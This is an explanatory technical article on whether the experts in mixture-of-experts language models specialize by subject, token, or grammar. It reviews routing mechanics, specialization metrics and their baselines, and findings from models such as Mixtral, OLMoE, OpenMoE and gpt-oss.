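# What the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize in

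## What is an expert, and how can one measure what it specializes in?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network for text that keeps most of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any one piece of text. This reduces the computation needed to run a model of a given size. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the French company Mistral AI that has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time. The architecture has since become the dominant choice for scaling up language models, as *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) notes.

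The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are sub-networks. Nobody assigns them subjects such as medicine or mathematics, though the name suggests it. Training adjusts the experts together with the mechanism that chooses among them, mainly to predict text better. Researchers have to find out afterwards how the work is divided among them, and their answers depend a good deal on what they measure.

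### From a token to an expert

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, changes the hidden state in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings". A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately, with no further reference to its neighbours. Both steps add their result to the hidden state and leave the old value in the sum:

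new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

In each layer of a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such blocks side by side, called experts. Each expert multiplies its input x by learned matrices to get a list of intermediate values h, its neurons, then multiplies h by another matrix to get back to the original size. In the common variant that Herbst and colleagues write out, h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x and E(x) = W_down h, where Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Each layer has its own set of experts, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next.

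The router decides which experts run. It is a small learned matrix W with one row per expert, and it works in three steps.

1. It multiplies the hidden state by W to get one score per expert: s = Wx.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
3. The top-k step keeps the k largest weights and sets the others to zero. The resulting weights are g₁ to g_N, for a layer with N experts.

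The layer's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

and since gᵢ is zero for every expert outside the top k, the computer never has to run those experts at all.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the top-k step keeps 0.64 and 0.24. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes this order. Mixtral instead picks the top two scores first and takes the softmax over those alone, which would give 0.73 and 0.27 here. Both methods choose the same experts but give them different weights, which matters for any measure that uses the weights.

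The router's only input is the hidden state, so it receives no label for the subject of the text and has no separate access to the surrounding words. If it sends legal prose and code to different experts, or verbs and nouns, the hidden state must already encode the difference in a form that a single matrix multiplication can detect.

Training usually encourages load balancing, because otherwise the router may keep selecting the same few experts and leave the others undertrained. Balance also keeps the hardware busy when experts sit on different chips. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the modern form of the sparse layer, included a penalty for uneven loads. According to *Demons in the Detail* (2025), the way developers compute such a penalty also affects specialization.

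### The models

Outsiders can record routing only in a model they can run, so the research repeatedly uses a few models with openly released weights. Mixtral has few, large experts. OpenMoE is an early academic project (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, *OpenMoE*, 2024). The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoE along with its training data and intermediate versions. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeekMoE-16B, Alibaba built Qwen3-30B-A3B, and OpenAI built gpt-oss-20b. The figures for the last two come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

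| Model | Routed experts per layer (N) | Active per token (k) | Shared experts | Chance level (k/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | none | 25% |
| OpenMoE-8B/32E | 32 | 2 | 1 | 6.25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none | 12.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none | 6.25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none | 12.5% |

A shared expert processes every token without going through the router, so routing statistics don't include it. In OpenMoE, it is an ordinary feed-forward block that runs alongside the routed experts. Some models don't have experts in every layer. OpenMoE-8B has them only in every sixth layer, and DeepSeekMoE-16B has a dense first layer.

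The ratio k/N is also called routing sparsity, and a smaller ratio means sparser routing. The table shows a move from few large experts to many small ones, called fine-grained experts. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued for this change by counting combinations. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four smaller ones and the router picks 8 of 64, the amount of computation stays the same, but the number of possible sets rises to about 4.4 billion. They hoped knowledge would then divide more finely among the experts. Newer models have gone further. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 512 experts, with 10 routed and 1 shared active per token, according to *Alibaba Qwen3.8*, a documentation page from the cloud host Vultr.

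### Counting what the router selects

The simplest measure is a routing share. Take text from one domain, meaning a subject or source as people label it, run it through the model, and record the router's choices in one layer. Then

routing share of expert E for domain D = (tokens from D for which the router selects E) / (all tokens from D)

Muennighoff and colleagues use this formula for OLMoE and call it "domain specialization". If the router chose at random, every expert would have a share of k/N.

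OLMoE selects 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so 1,000 tokens from arXiv, the repository of scientific preprints, produce 8,000 selections. An even spread would give each expert 125 selections, or 12.5% of the tokens, which is the chance level in the table. If the router picks one expert for 400 of the 1,000 tokens, that expert's share is 40%, more than three times the chance level.

This expert's share of arXiv tokens is not enough to show that it specializes in science. If the router also picks it for 38% of the tokens in novels and 41% of those in news stories, it is simply a busy expert, maybe one that processes commas and common short words. If its share on other text is 12%, the router does pick it more often for arXiv papers. The share should therefore be compared with the same expert's share on other text, and the uniform level is only a rough guide. Some published metrics skip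 this comparison. *DBES* (2026), a suite of metrics for expert specialization, scores a model by how far its expert use within a single domain departs from uniform. A layer with a few busy experts would score high on every domain, even if its routing were the same for all of them.

One can also measure the reverse, the share of the expert's tokens that come from the domain. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), a set-up for studying routing in small models, uses a measure of this kind called "routing purity", which is high when an expert's tokens all come from one domain. The two fractions can leave opposite impressions. In OLMoE's training data, arXiv supplies about 21 billion of 4,060 billion tokens, or half a percent. If the model receives a million tokens in that proportion, the expert from the example will process 2,000 of the 5,000 arXiv tokens (40%) and 119,400 of the 995,000 others (12%),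 so fewer than 2% of its tokens will come from arXiv. An expert can therefore process a remarkable share of the scientific text even though nearly all its tokens come from web pages.

Routing shares can also hide specialization. An expert might run only on closing brackets in mathematical formulas, and only in arXiv papers. All its tokens would come from arXiv, but they might be just 3% of the arXiv tokens, far below the 12.5% expected by chance, so a chart of routing shares would make the expert look as if it avoided science.

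Dividing each fraction by its own base rate removes the conflict. The expert's share of arXiv (40%) divided by its share of all text (about 12.1%) is 3.3. The arXiv part of its load (about 1.65%) divided by the arXiv part of all text (0.5%) is also 3.3. By Bayes' rule the two ratios are always equal.

Mutual information condenses these ratios into one number for a whole layer:

I(E; D) = Σ p(e, d) log [ p(e, d) / (p(e) p(d)) ]

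The fraction inside the logarithm is the ratio just computed, and the sum averages its logarithm over all pairs of expert and domain. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) divides the result by the entropy of the domain labels, so that 0 means every domain uses the experts in the same proportions and 1 means the choice of expert fully determines the domain. The value can be high even when loads are balanced, because every expert can receive the same total number of tokens while drawing them from different domains. A finite sample will nearly always give a value somewhat above zero, so a study needs a baseline. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), which uses linguistic categories in place of domains, gets its baseline from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data score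 at least as high as the real data.

#### Shares by vocabulary item

The same method can measure specialization in individual tokens, for example by counting the fraction of occurrences of "Tuesday" for which the router selects expert E. Muennighoff and colleagues compute this both for the token the model is reading and for the token that comes next, since the hidden state carries information about both. In part of their analysis, they count only the highest-scoring expert, which lowers the chance level from 12.5% to 1/64 (1.6%). They also drop tokens that appear fewer than ten times, because a rare token can reach 100% by luck.

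For OpenMoE, Xue and colleagues instead listed the tokens that each expert processes most. Such lists also reflect how common each token is in the language. The line break, for example, is among the top tokens of experts 0, 21 and 30, which is unsurprising because the model's training data included a lot of code.

An expert's shares by domain and by vocabulary item are not independent evidence of what it specializes in. Scientific papers contain more units of measurement than novels, so an expert for units would look partly specialized in science even if the router responded only to the token itself.

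The chance level depends on the denominator, which can mislead readers who compare papers. For the same Mixtral layers, Jiang and colleagues mark chance at 1/8 and Muennighoff and colleagues mark it at 25%. Both are right because Mixtral selects two experts per token, so an expert's even share is one eighth of all selections and one quarter of all tokens.

#### Comparing sets and distributions

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, measure how far the experts used on two texts overlap. For each text, they rank the experts by use and keep the smallest set that accounts for a given share of the selections, such as 80%. They then compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set has 20 experts and 15 appear in both, the similarity is 15/25, or 60%.

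Whether 60% is a high similarity depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets of 20 out of 64 experts would have a similarity of about 19%. But when the router spreads its selections almost evenly, it takes 52 of the 64 experts to account for 80% of the selections, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 68%. An overlap figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap of other pairs of texts.

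Herbst and colleagues compare each expert with its own layer. They sort the vocabulary into groups of similar tokens, record what proportion of an expert's tokens fall into each group (P), and do the same for the layer as a whole (Q). The distance between the two is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The divergence is 0 for an expert with the same mix of tokens as the layer's average and approaches 1 for an expert that processes a narrow set of tokens that other experts rarely process. Small samples inflate it. An expert that processed 20 tokens must leave nearly all of 5,000 groups empty, so it will look highly specialized however its tokens were chosen. Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from the layer's average, and use its divergence as the baseline.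 The divergence also depends on the number of groups, which they vary from 10 to 5,000. Splitting groups into smaller ones can raise the divergence but never lower it, so a higher value with finer groups is partly a result of the splitting itself.

### Selection and contribution

All of these measures, as described so far, treat a selected expert as one that did some work. It may have done very little. An expert can produce a vector close to zero, and the token's hidden state then moves on almost unchanged. Herbst and colleagues measure an expert's contribution to a token as

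g‖E(x)‖

the router weight times the length of the expert's output vector. Suppose the router gives one expert a weight of 0.5 and another a weight of 0.1, and their outputs have lengths 1 and 10. The contributions are 0.5 and 1.0, and the expert with the much smaller weight has moved the hidden state twice as far. A count of selections would treat the two as equal, and the router weights alone would put them in the wrong order.

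Contribution reflects the length of an expert's output but not its direction, so two large outputs may partly cancel, or push the hidden state in a direction that later layers hardly use. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because a softmax over all the experts yields smaller weights than a softmax over the selected few.

### Three claims in one word

Studies that report "specialization" may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

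The weakest claim about an expert's specialization is that the router picks it more often for certain inputs. Given a proper baseline, routing shares, mutual information and set overlap can establish this claim, but no stronger one.

A stronger claim is that the expert does something to those inputs that other experts would not do. Routing measures cannot establish this. In upcycling, for example, developers build a mixture-of-experts model by copying the feed-forward block of a trained dense model into every expert. Immediately after the copying, a router could send all legal text to one expert and all code to another, with perfect scores on every routing measure, even though both experts compute the same function. One expert can also do different things on different inputs. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that the order of importance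 of the neurons inside an expert changes between domains, which would not happen if domains differed only in their routing. Evidence about what an expert computes has to come from its output, either from which words it makes more likely or from what the model gets wrong when researchers switch the expert off.

The third claim is that a person can describe what the expert does. An expert might have a sharp and consistent function that matches no human category, or it might have several functions. *RouterInterp* (2026) contrasts experts that each cover one coherent domain with experts that each cover several unrelated "micro-domains". Routing could be equally selective in both cases, but a short label would be accurate only in the first. "Science" would also be a poor label for the expert that handles closing brackets, even though every token it processes comes from a scientific paper. To test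 a label, Herbst and colleagues give it to a language model along with texts that weren't used to write it, and check whether the model can tell from the label alone which of those texts activate the expert.

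## Do experts divide the work by subject?

The most influential study of this question, by Mixtral's developers (Jiang and colleagues, January 2024), found that the model's experts do not specialize in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They ran the model on parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text labelled by source, and counted how often the router selected each of the eight experts in the first layer, a middle one and the last (layers 0, 15 and 31). The distributions for arXiv preprints, PubMed biomedical abstracts and PhilPapers philosophy papers were very similar in all three layers.

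Only DM Mathematics, a set of synthetic maths problems, gave a slightly different distribution. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to the artificial text, which covers little of ordinary language. The difference was clearest in the first and last layers, where the hidden state is close to the token the model has just read and the one it is about to predict, respectively. They concluded that routing seemed to follow syntax more than subject, and many later papers start from that conclusion.

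The evidence, though influential, is limited to bar charts for eight sources and three of Mixtral's 32 layers, with no statistic for how much two distributions differ. Narrow experts would also be hard to find in Mixtral because each expert processes a quarter of all tokens on average, so even a biology expert would mostly process tokens from other subjects.

Xue and colleagues found much the same in OpenMoE. Text from web pages, books, Wikipedia, arXiv and code repositories spread almost evenly over the experts, although expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more text from books. Code in four programming languages (Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python) was not clearly concentrated in particular experts either. The charts cover only the model's third expert layer, because the other layers looked similar.

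OpenMoE's experts specialized more clearly by natural language. On transcripts of TED talks in 12 languages, the router strongly favoured experts 5 and 16 for both simplified and traditional Chinese, and expert 14 for both Japanese and Korean. The transcripts are translations of one another, so the subject stays roughly constant while the words and grammar change. The router's choice of experts therefore changed a lot when the words changed but the subject didn't, and only a little when the subject changed within mostly English text.

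Token identity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Japanese and Korean use different scripts and share few tokens. Their hidden states must have something else in common, perhaps similar grammar or just rarity in the training data. Later studies, including *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), also find language preferences, mainly in early and late layers. The 2025 study also identifies experts for mathematics and medicine, none of which also specialize in languages.

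### Experts far above chance in OLMoE

The OLMoE paper reported a very different result in September 2024. In the model's first layer, one expert receives nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, against a chance level of 12.5%. Many other experts have shares well above or well below chance for particular sources, and in layer 7 the router often favours the same experts for arXiv and for code from GitHub. Text from C4, a general web crawl, is spread much more evenly across the experts. If some experts simply received more tokens of every kind, they would stand out in web text too.

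OLMoE's developers ran the same analysis on Mixtral. Its experts stayed close to their chance level of 25% in every layer and for every source, specialized or general. The two papers therefore disagree because the models differ, not because one team measured better. The number of experts limits how strong a preference can get, so a complete specialist would reach only four times the chance level in Mixtral, compared with eight times in OLMoE. But Mixtral's experts are far below that limit. OLMoE's developers suspect that Mixtral's experts all began as copies of one dense model's feed-forward block.

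### The same test on a newer model

*RouterInterp* repeats the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile, including scientific, legal, code and web text. For each expert and source, it divides the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of the whole corpus, so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

In layers 4, 12 and 20, the ratios cluster tightly around 1, and most are at or slightly below it. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. A few experts do have strong spikes for GitHub or arXiv, but the paper treats these as illustrations and takes the overall distribution as evidence against experts that match the Pile's sources. It cautions that the real domains could cut across the Pile's labels or be syntactic.

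The test is good at ruling out a complete division by source, but it could easily miss a milder one. Suppose the 16 sources are equally large and each has one dedicated expert in a layer, which receives every token from that source, while the router picks the other three experts for each token at random. Of the layer's 32 × 16 = 512 pairs of expert and source, 16, or 3%, would have a ratio of about 6.5. The rest would have ratios between about 0.6 and 1. A curve drawn over all pairs would show a hump near 1 and a barely visible tail, even though every source had its own dedicated expert. Distinguishing this arrangement from a few accidental spikes would require checking whether the same experts still have high ratios for the same sources on new text.

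### Does boosting an expert help with a subject?

Routing counts alone can't show whether an expert helps with a subject. Herbst and colleagues expect the router to send a domain expert text from its domain, and the expert's output to make words from that domain more likely. Do, Le and Tran (2026) go further in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* by changing the routing to see how it affects the model's answers. They examined ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, including OLMoE, DeepSeekMoE, three Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models.

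Their method has three steps.

1. They find the tokens in a subject's exam questions that most affect the model's prediction error. They multiply each token's input vector, entry by entry, by the gradient of the error and take the length of the result. The top 15% to 50% of tokens count as "domain-specific" and the rest as "common".
2. They score every expert E on the subject D:

   score(E) = P(E | D) × [P(specific | E) − P(common | E)]

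P(E | D) is how often the router selects the expert for tokens on that subject, and the bracketed term compares the two kinds of token the expert receives. The researchers multiply the router weights of the highest-scoring experts by a constant, rescale the weights and have the model answer the questions.

The test questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question and 14 subject areas. On a tenth of its mathematics questions, tripling the weight of a single expert improved all ten models by 3% to 45%. Do and colleagues conclude that each of the models contains at least one expert for mathematics.

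They then boosted about 1% of the experts in four of the models and tested those models on mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry. They compared this with RICE, which boosts experts linked to the "thinking" tokens of reasoning models, and with a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of parameters on the task. The table gives average accuracy over the four subjects.

| Model | Unchanged | RICE | Fine-tuning | Boosted "domain experts" |
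|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.8% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 66.9% | 66.6% | 69.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.4% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 67.1% |

The improvements show that steering works, but they are weak evidence for subject experts. The score never compares one subject with another, so an expert that handles influential tokens in any kind of exam question could come top for mathematics, biology and chemistry alike. The formula also behaves oddly when few tokens count as specific, because frequent use lowers the score once the bracket is negative. With a cut-off of 15%, an expert with an average mix of tokens has a bracket of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.7. If it handles only 1% of the mathematics tokens, it scores −0.007. An expert that handles 40% of them, with twice the usual proportion of specific ones, scores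 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.16 and ranks lower. The ranking makes sense only if some experts receive mostly specific tokens.

The comparisons also don't settle whether the subject matters, because none of them boosts a random expert or the top expert for another subject. In gpt-oss-120b, RICE achieves 12.3 of the 14.5 points of improvement without selecting experts for their subject knowledge. The largest gain is in chemistry, from 50.2% to 79.2%, but fine-tuning reaches 79.8% there. Most of this gain seems to come from fixing something that was holding the model back in general.

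One possibility is that boosting reduces unproductive reasoning. In an example from Do and colleagues, the unchanged gpt-oss-20b tries more than 20 numerical guesses on a competition problem and then gives a wrong answer, while the boosted model finds the right one. They also note that boosted models can answer with fewer thinking tokens. Any intervention that reduced unproductive reasoning would raise a model's scores in every subject.

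Results for different settings also suggest that the score did not rank the biology experts highest. The unchanged gpt-oss-20b answered 76.4% of the biology questions correctly. Boosting the five highest-scoring experts should have helped if they specialized in biology, but it lowered accuracy to 73.6%. Boosting ten lowered it to 73.3%, boosting 20 raised it to 78.7%, and boosting 50 lowered it to 74.1%. When the multiplier for the 20 experts was 0.1, which should weaken them, accuracy was 77.0%, slightly above the unchanged model. The paper's main biology result for this model, 78.7%, comes from the best of these settings.

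The strongest evidence in the paper's favour is that experts selected on MMLU-Pro also helped on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where gpt-oss-20b's average rose from 52.5% to 79.5%. A gain that large is hard to attribute to luck, but smaller ones could be luck. The biology scores are multiples of one nineteenth, which implies 19 questions, so Qwen3-30B-Instruct's 5.3-point gain in biology is one more correct answer.

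### When a subject preference is a word preference

Suppose a router looks only at the current token and ignores everything around it. An expert's share of a domain would then be

share(E, D) = Σ P(w | D) × P(E | w)

where the sum runs over all vocabulary items w. The domain affects this number only through how often each token occurs in it. Take an expert that receives every equals sign and every line break, plus 5% of all other tokens. If those two items make up 15% of the tokens in code and 3% in prose, the expert's share will be 19% for code and 8% for prose. It would look like a code expert, though the router had no information about code as such.

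OpenMoE's expert 21 seems to be an example of this. Xue and colleagues attribute its preference for code and mathematics to its preference for "=", "and" and line breaks, which are common in both. They think the clearer preferences they saw for mathematics in chatbot conversations have a similar cause, since mathematical tasks contain more special tokens.

OLMoE's experts partly fit this pattern too. Expert 4 in layer 7, which the router often selects for both arXiv and GitHub text, specializes in measurements and units such as "GHz", which are common in papers and probably in code. Expert 3 in the same layer is among the three most active on books, and its tokens include "grandmother", "brother" and "daughter". *What Gets Activated* (2026) selects "domain experts" by a statistical criterion and then examines which tokens activate them. These experts respond to words such as "revolution"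 and "treaty" on general knowledge questions, and to "percent" and "multiple" on mathematics.

These experts are more than word detectors. An expert for family relationships has a specialty that a person would recognize, and it may well store knowledge about families. But it shouldn't be called a "fiction" expert, because it should be just as active in a news story about somebody's brother.

Words alone don't explain every domain preference, however. The expert that receives nearly all of arXiv's tokens in OLMoE's first layer must also receive nearly every comma, "the" and "of" in those papers. If routing depended only on the token, that expert would receive the same tokens in web pages too. Because they make up a large part of any English text, the expert's share of web text would be far above 12.5%. Yet OLMoE's developers found fairly balanced routing on web text, so the choice of expert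 probably depends on the surrounding text as well. This is possible even in the first layer, because attention runs before the router. In six other comparisons of this kind, each on a different model, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* finds that most of the difference between domains inside the experts remains when only tokens shared by all the domains are compared.

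### When even routing hides a division

Concluding from even routing that experts don't specialize is just as unsafe. The Pile labels whole documents, but a router handles single tokens, and most tokens in a biology abstract are articles, prepositions, numbers and punctuation that have nothing to do with biology.

Suppose 5% of the tokens in PubMed abstracts are biological terms, and one expert receives all of them along with a chance share of the other tokens. In Mixtral, where the chance share is 25%, that expert would receive 5% + 0.95 × 25% = 28.8% of the PubMed tokens, only 1.15 times the chance level. Readers could easily miss a difference this small on Mixtral's bar charts. The same specialty would be easier to see in a model with sparser routing, such as OLMoE, where the expert's share would be 16.9%, or 1.35 times chance.

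Neurons within the experts can also divide the work by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examines single neurons in six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. It measures a neuron's importance for a token as the router weight times the length of the vector that the neuron adds. It then combines these values over all tokens of a domain and keeps the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two separate samples from the same domain share 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains share 15% to 24% and random sets would share about 6%.

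Some of this overlap could come from routing alone, because two samples of medical text will use similar experts and therefore similar neurons. The paper checks this against a baseline that keeps the number of top neurons in each expert fixed but chooses the neurons at random. The real overlap is 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the samples share top neurons within an expert as well as sharing experts.

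The same study finds more domain routing than Mixtral's charts suggest. For each domain, it identifies the experts that hold an unusually large share of the neurons important only to that domain. These experts make up 13% to 23% of the total and hold 66% to 83% of such neurons. On new text, they receive a larger share of the router's selections for their own domain than for the others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 13.5 in OLMoE, but by less than 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE. Mixtral is therefore at the low end of the range for domain routing, which is unusual compared with newer models.

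Some of these "domains" differ in more than subject. Chinese and code differ from English prose in nearly every token, so they are easier to separate than biology and philosophy. Format matters too. Two samples with the same content category or language share only about 35% of their top neurons on average when one consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of text for free generation, compared with more than 60% for samples in the same format. A study that takes its medical text from exam questions and its code from programming tasks will therefore partly measure differences in format.

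### Training a model to divide by subject

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) showed in *EMO* that changing how a model trains can make its experts divide the work more cleanly by subject. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Each layer had 128 experts, including one shared expert. One model trained in the usual way. In the other, called EMO, the router first picked a pool of experts for each document, and every token in that document had to use experts from the pool. The size of the pool varied from document to document. The model received no subject labels, but tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so the rule encouraged the model to use the same group of experts for a given subject.

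Wang, Bhagia and Min clustered tokens by their routing. In the model trained the usual way, the clusters grouped tokens by type of word, with descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", and each document's tokens were scattered over many clusters. EMO's clusters had descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections", and most of a document's tokens fell into the same cluster.

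They also compared 24 human-labelled categories of web pages, using 20 million documents. For each category they averaged the router's weights, then measured how similar the averages were on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs of categories in the ordinary model, and mostly below 0.4 in EMO. If the router used all experts evenly in every category, the similarity would be 1, so even the ordinary model treats subjects somewhat differently.

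In the more telling test, the researchers took each subject area of MMLU, an exam with four options per question, and deleted all but the quarter of the experts that the router favoured most for that subject. EMO lost about one percentage point of accuracy, and the ordinary model lost more than ten. The ordinary model had scored only 42.4% before the deletion, and guessing would give 25%, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Its knowledge of a subject was therefore not confined to the experts that the router favoured most for that subject.

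Removing fewer experts can give a different impression. *RouterInterp* cites work in which models kept most of their ability to write code after losing half of their experts. The paper notes that this result shows the remaining experts take part in coding, but not what else they do.

Dividing the work by subject lowered EMO's overall quality only slightly. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and slightly lower on the other four groups of tests, with the largest gap on school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%). Mixture-of-experts layers can therefore organize themselves by subject, but in this pair of models they did so only with an extra rule about documents.

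## Does the route follow the token, its grammar or its position?

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the ordinary model's clusters with terms such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", which don't show what the router responds to. The router might send "the" to an expert because it is that particular token, because it is a definite article, or because it often comes at the start of a sentence.

If routing follows token identity, "run" goes to the same experts in "they run" and "a long run". If routing follows grammar, the verb "run" and the noun "run" go to different experts, and the verb shares its experts with other verbs such as "eat". If routing follows position, the 500th token of a text goes to much the same experts whatever the token is. Most of the published evidence fits more than one of these predictions.

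### Token identity

OpenMoE makes the strongest claim that routing follows token identity. Xue and colleagues recorded which of the 32 experts in the model's third expert layer received a few chosen tokens across many sentences. Each token went mostly to the same few experts, even though "ed" ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be an article or the start of "another". Xue and colleagues called this pattern "context-independent specialization" and concluded that the router relies on the token's ID in the vocabulary, not on any higher-level meaning.

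To check that these tokens were not exceptions, Xue and colleagues took every token with more than 128 occurrences and calculated the standard deviation of its routing across the experts. The deviation is zero for a token that the router spreads evenly, and highest for one that always goes to the same two experts. It was fairly high for most tokens. They were confident enough to suggest removing the trainable router after the early part of training. They also suggested running the feed-forward step in parallel with attention, since a router that ignores context doesn't need the output of attention.

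Routing by token alone can work well. *ST-MoE* (2022), a paper on training stable mixture-of-experts models, cites earlier work on "hash layers", which replace the learned router with a fixed random rule. Models with hash layers were competitive with models that learned their routing.

OpenMoE's router still tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, so its choices are not random. The ten tokens that expert 31 processes most include "can", "will" and "would", and the list for expert 30 includes "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 appears to prefer code and mathematics because it processes many equals signs and line breaks. The equals sign is the better explanation, because it appears on very few of the 32 top-ten lists, while the line break appears on most of them.

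The line break also counts against the strict version of the claim. OpenMoE's router selects two experts per token, so if the route depended on the token alone, any vocabulary item could appear on at most two lists in a layer. The line break is on more than twenty, and "the" is on about a third of them. Since both tokens are very common, one pair of experts may still receive most of their occurrences, but something other than the token's identity must affect how the rest are routed.

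Xue and colleagues found the same dependence on the token in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral. Like OLMoE's developers, they suspect the difference arises because Mixtral was upcycled from a dense model. They add that an upcycled model's hidden states would already encode meaning in context when the router began to learn. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they inferred Mixtral's history from a social media post.

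#### Words that go together in OLMoE

The table shows some of OLMoE's routing shares by vocabulary item for layer 7, near the middle of the model, on a sample of web text. The shares count only the highest-scoring expert, so the chance level is 1.6%.

| Expert in layer 7 | Apparent specialty | Share of the item's occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Place names | "Iraq" 95%, "Lebanon" 90%, "Egypt" 86% |
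| 7 | Religion | "Jesus" 98%, "Holy" 80%, "Christ" 65% |
| 3 | Family | "brother" 91%, "daughter" 78%, "husband" 70% |
| 37 | Dates and sport | "Sunday", "Christmas", "Olympic" and "rugby", all 100% |
| 4 | Measurement | "sq" 89%, "PCR" 46%, "median" 41% |
| 27 | Non-Latin characters | many Cyrillic and Devanagari letters at 100% |
| 23 | Connecting words | "Therefore" 55%, "So" 46%, "But" 38% |

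Part of speech cannot explain these groups, because "Lebanon", "Jesus" and "Sunday" are all proper nouns but go to three different experts. The groups are also not arbitrary, unlike those in a hash layer, because training gives related words similar vectors and the router gives similar vectors similar scores. A router that responded only to the token would therefore still produce experts with recognizable themes.

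The percentages also show that the token determines the route more strongly for some words than for others. Expert 7 is almost always the first choice for "Jesus", while expert 23 is the first choice for fewer than half of the occurrences of "But".

In some cases the route may depend as much on the next token as on the current one. Expert 58 receives 86% to 100% of the occurrences of several kinds of opening bracket. It is also the first choice for most tokens just before "see", "which" and "including", but these words often follow an opening bracket, so the two preferences could be the same. The table draws on only ten of the layer's 64 experts, which the developers selected.

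Similar groups appear in a model with no separate router matrix. *Self-Routing* (2026) describes a design that takes the experts' scores from designated coordinates of the hidden state. On about 4.5 million tokens of web text, the most common tokens for each expert included groups of punctuation marks, function words such as "of" and "the", numbers and beginnings of words.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 63.1% of tokens in gpt-oss-20b from each token's own expert selections across the layers, and 91.2% from the selections for a whole 32-token sequence. So one can usually infer the token from the route, but not necessarily the route from the token. A token could have a dozen different routes, depending on its context, and still be easy to identify if no other token used them.

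*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compares the top neurons for different domains on all tokens and on shared tokens, those that appear in every text sample, which helps show how much the token itself contributes. In OLMoE, the overlap between domains was 23.7% on all tokens and 48.2% on shared ones. The token therefore accounts for part of what domains have in common, but identical tokens still use partly different neurons in different domains. Each model had only 6 to 11 shared vocabulary items, which made up 9% to 16% of the text, so the result may not hold for rarer words.

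### Grammar

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the idea that experts specialize in grammar to a 2017 translation model with a layer of 2,048 experts, and lists later models with experts for punctuation, articles, verbs and numbers.

The best-known examples come from *ST-MoE*. Its model has an encoder, which reads a text with short passages missing, and a decoder, which writes the missing passages. Each has six mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts per layer. The researchers passed a batch of text through the model and inspected by hand which tokens went to which expert.

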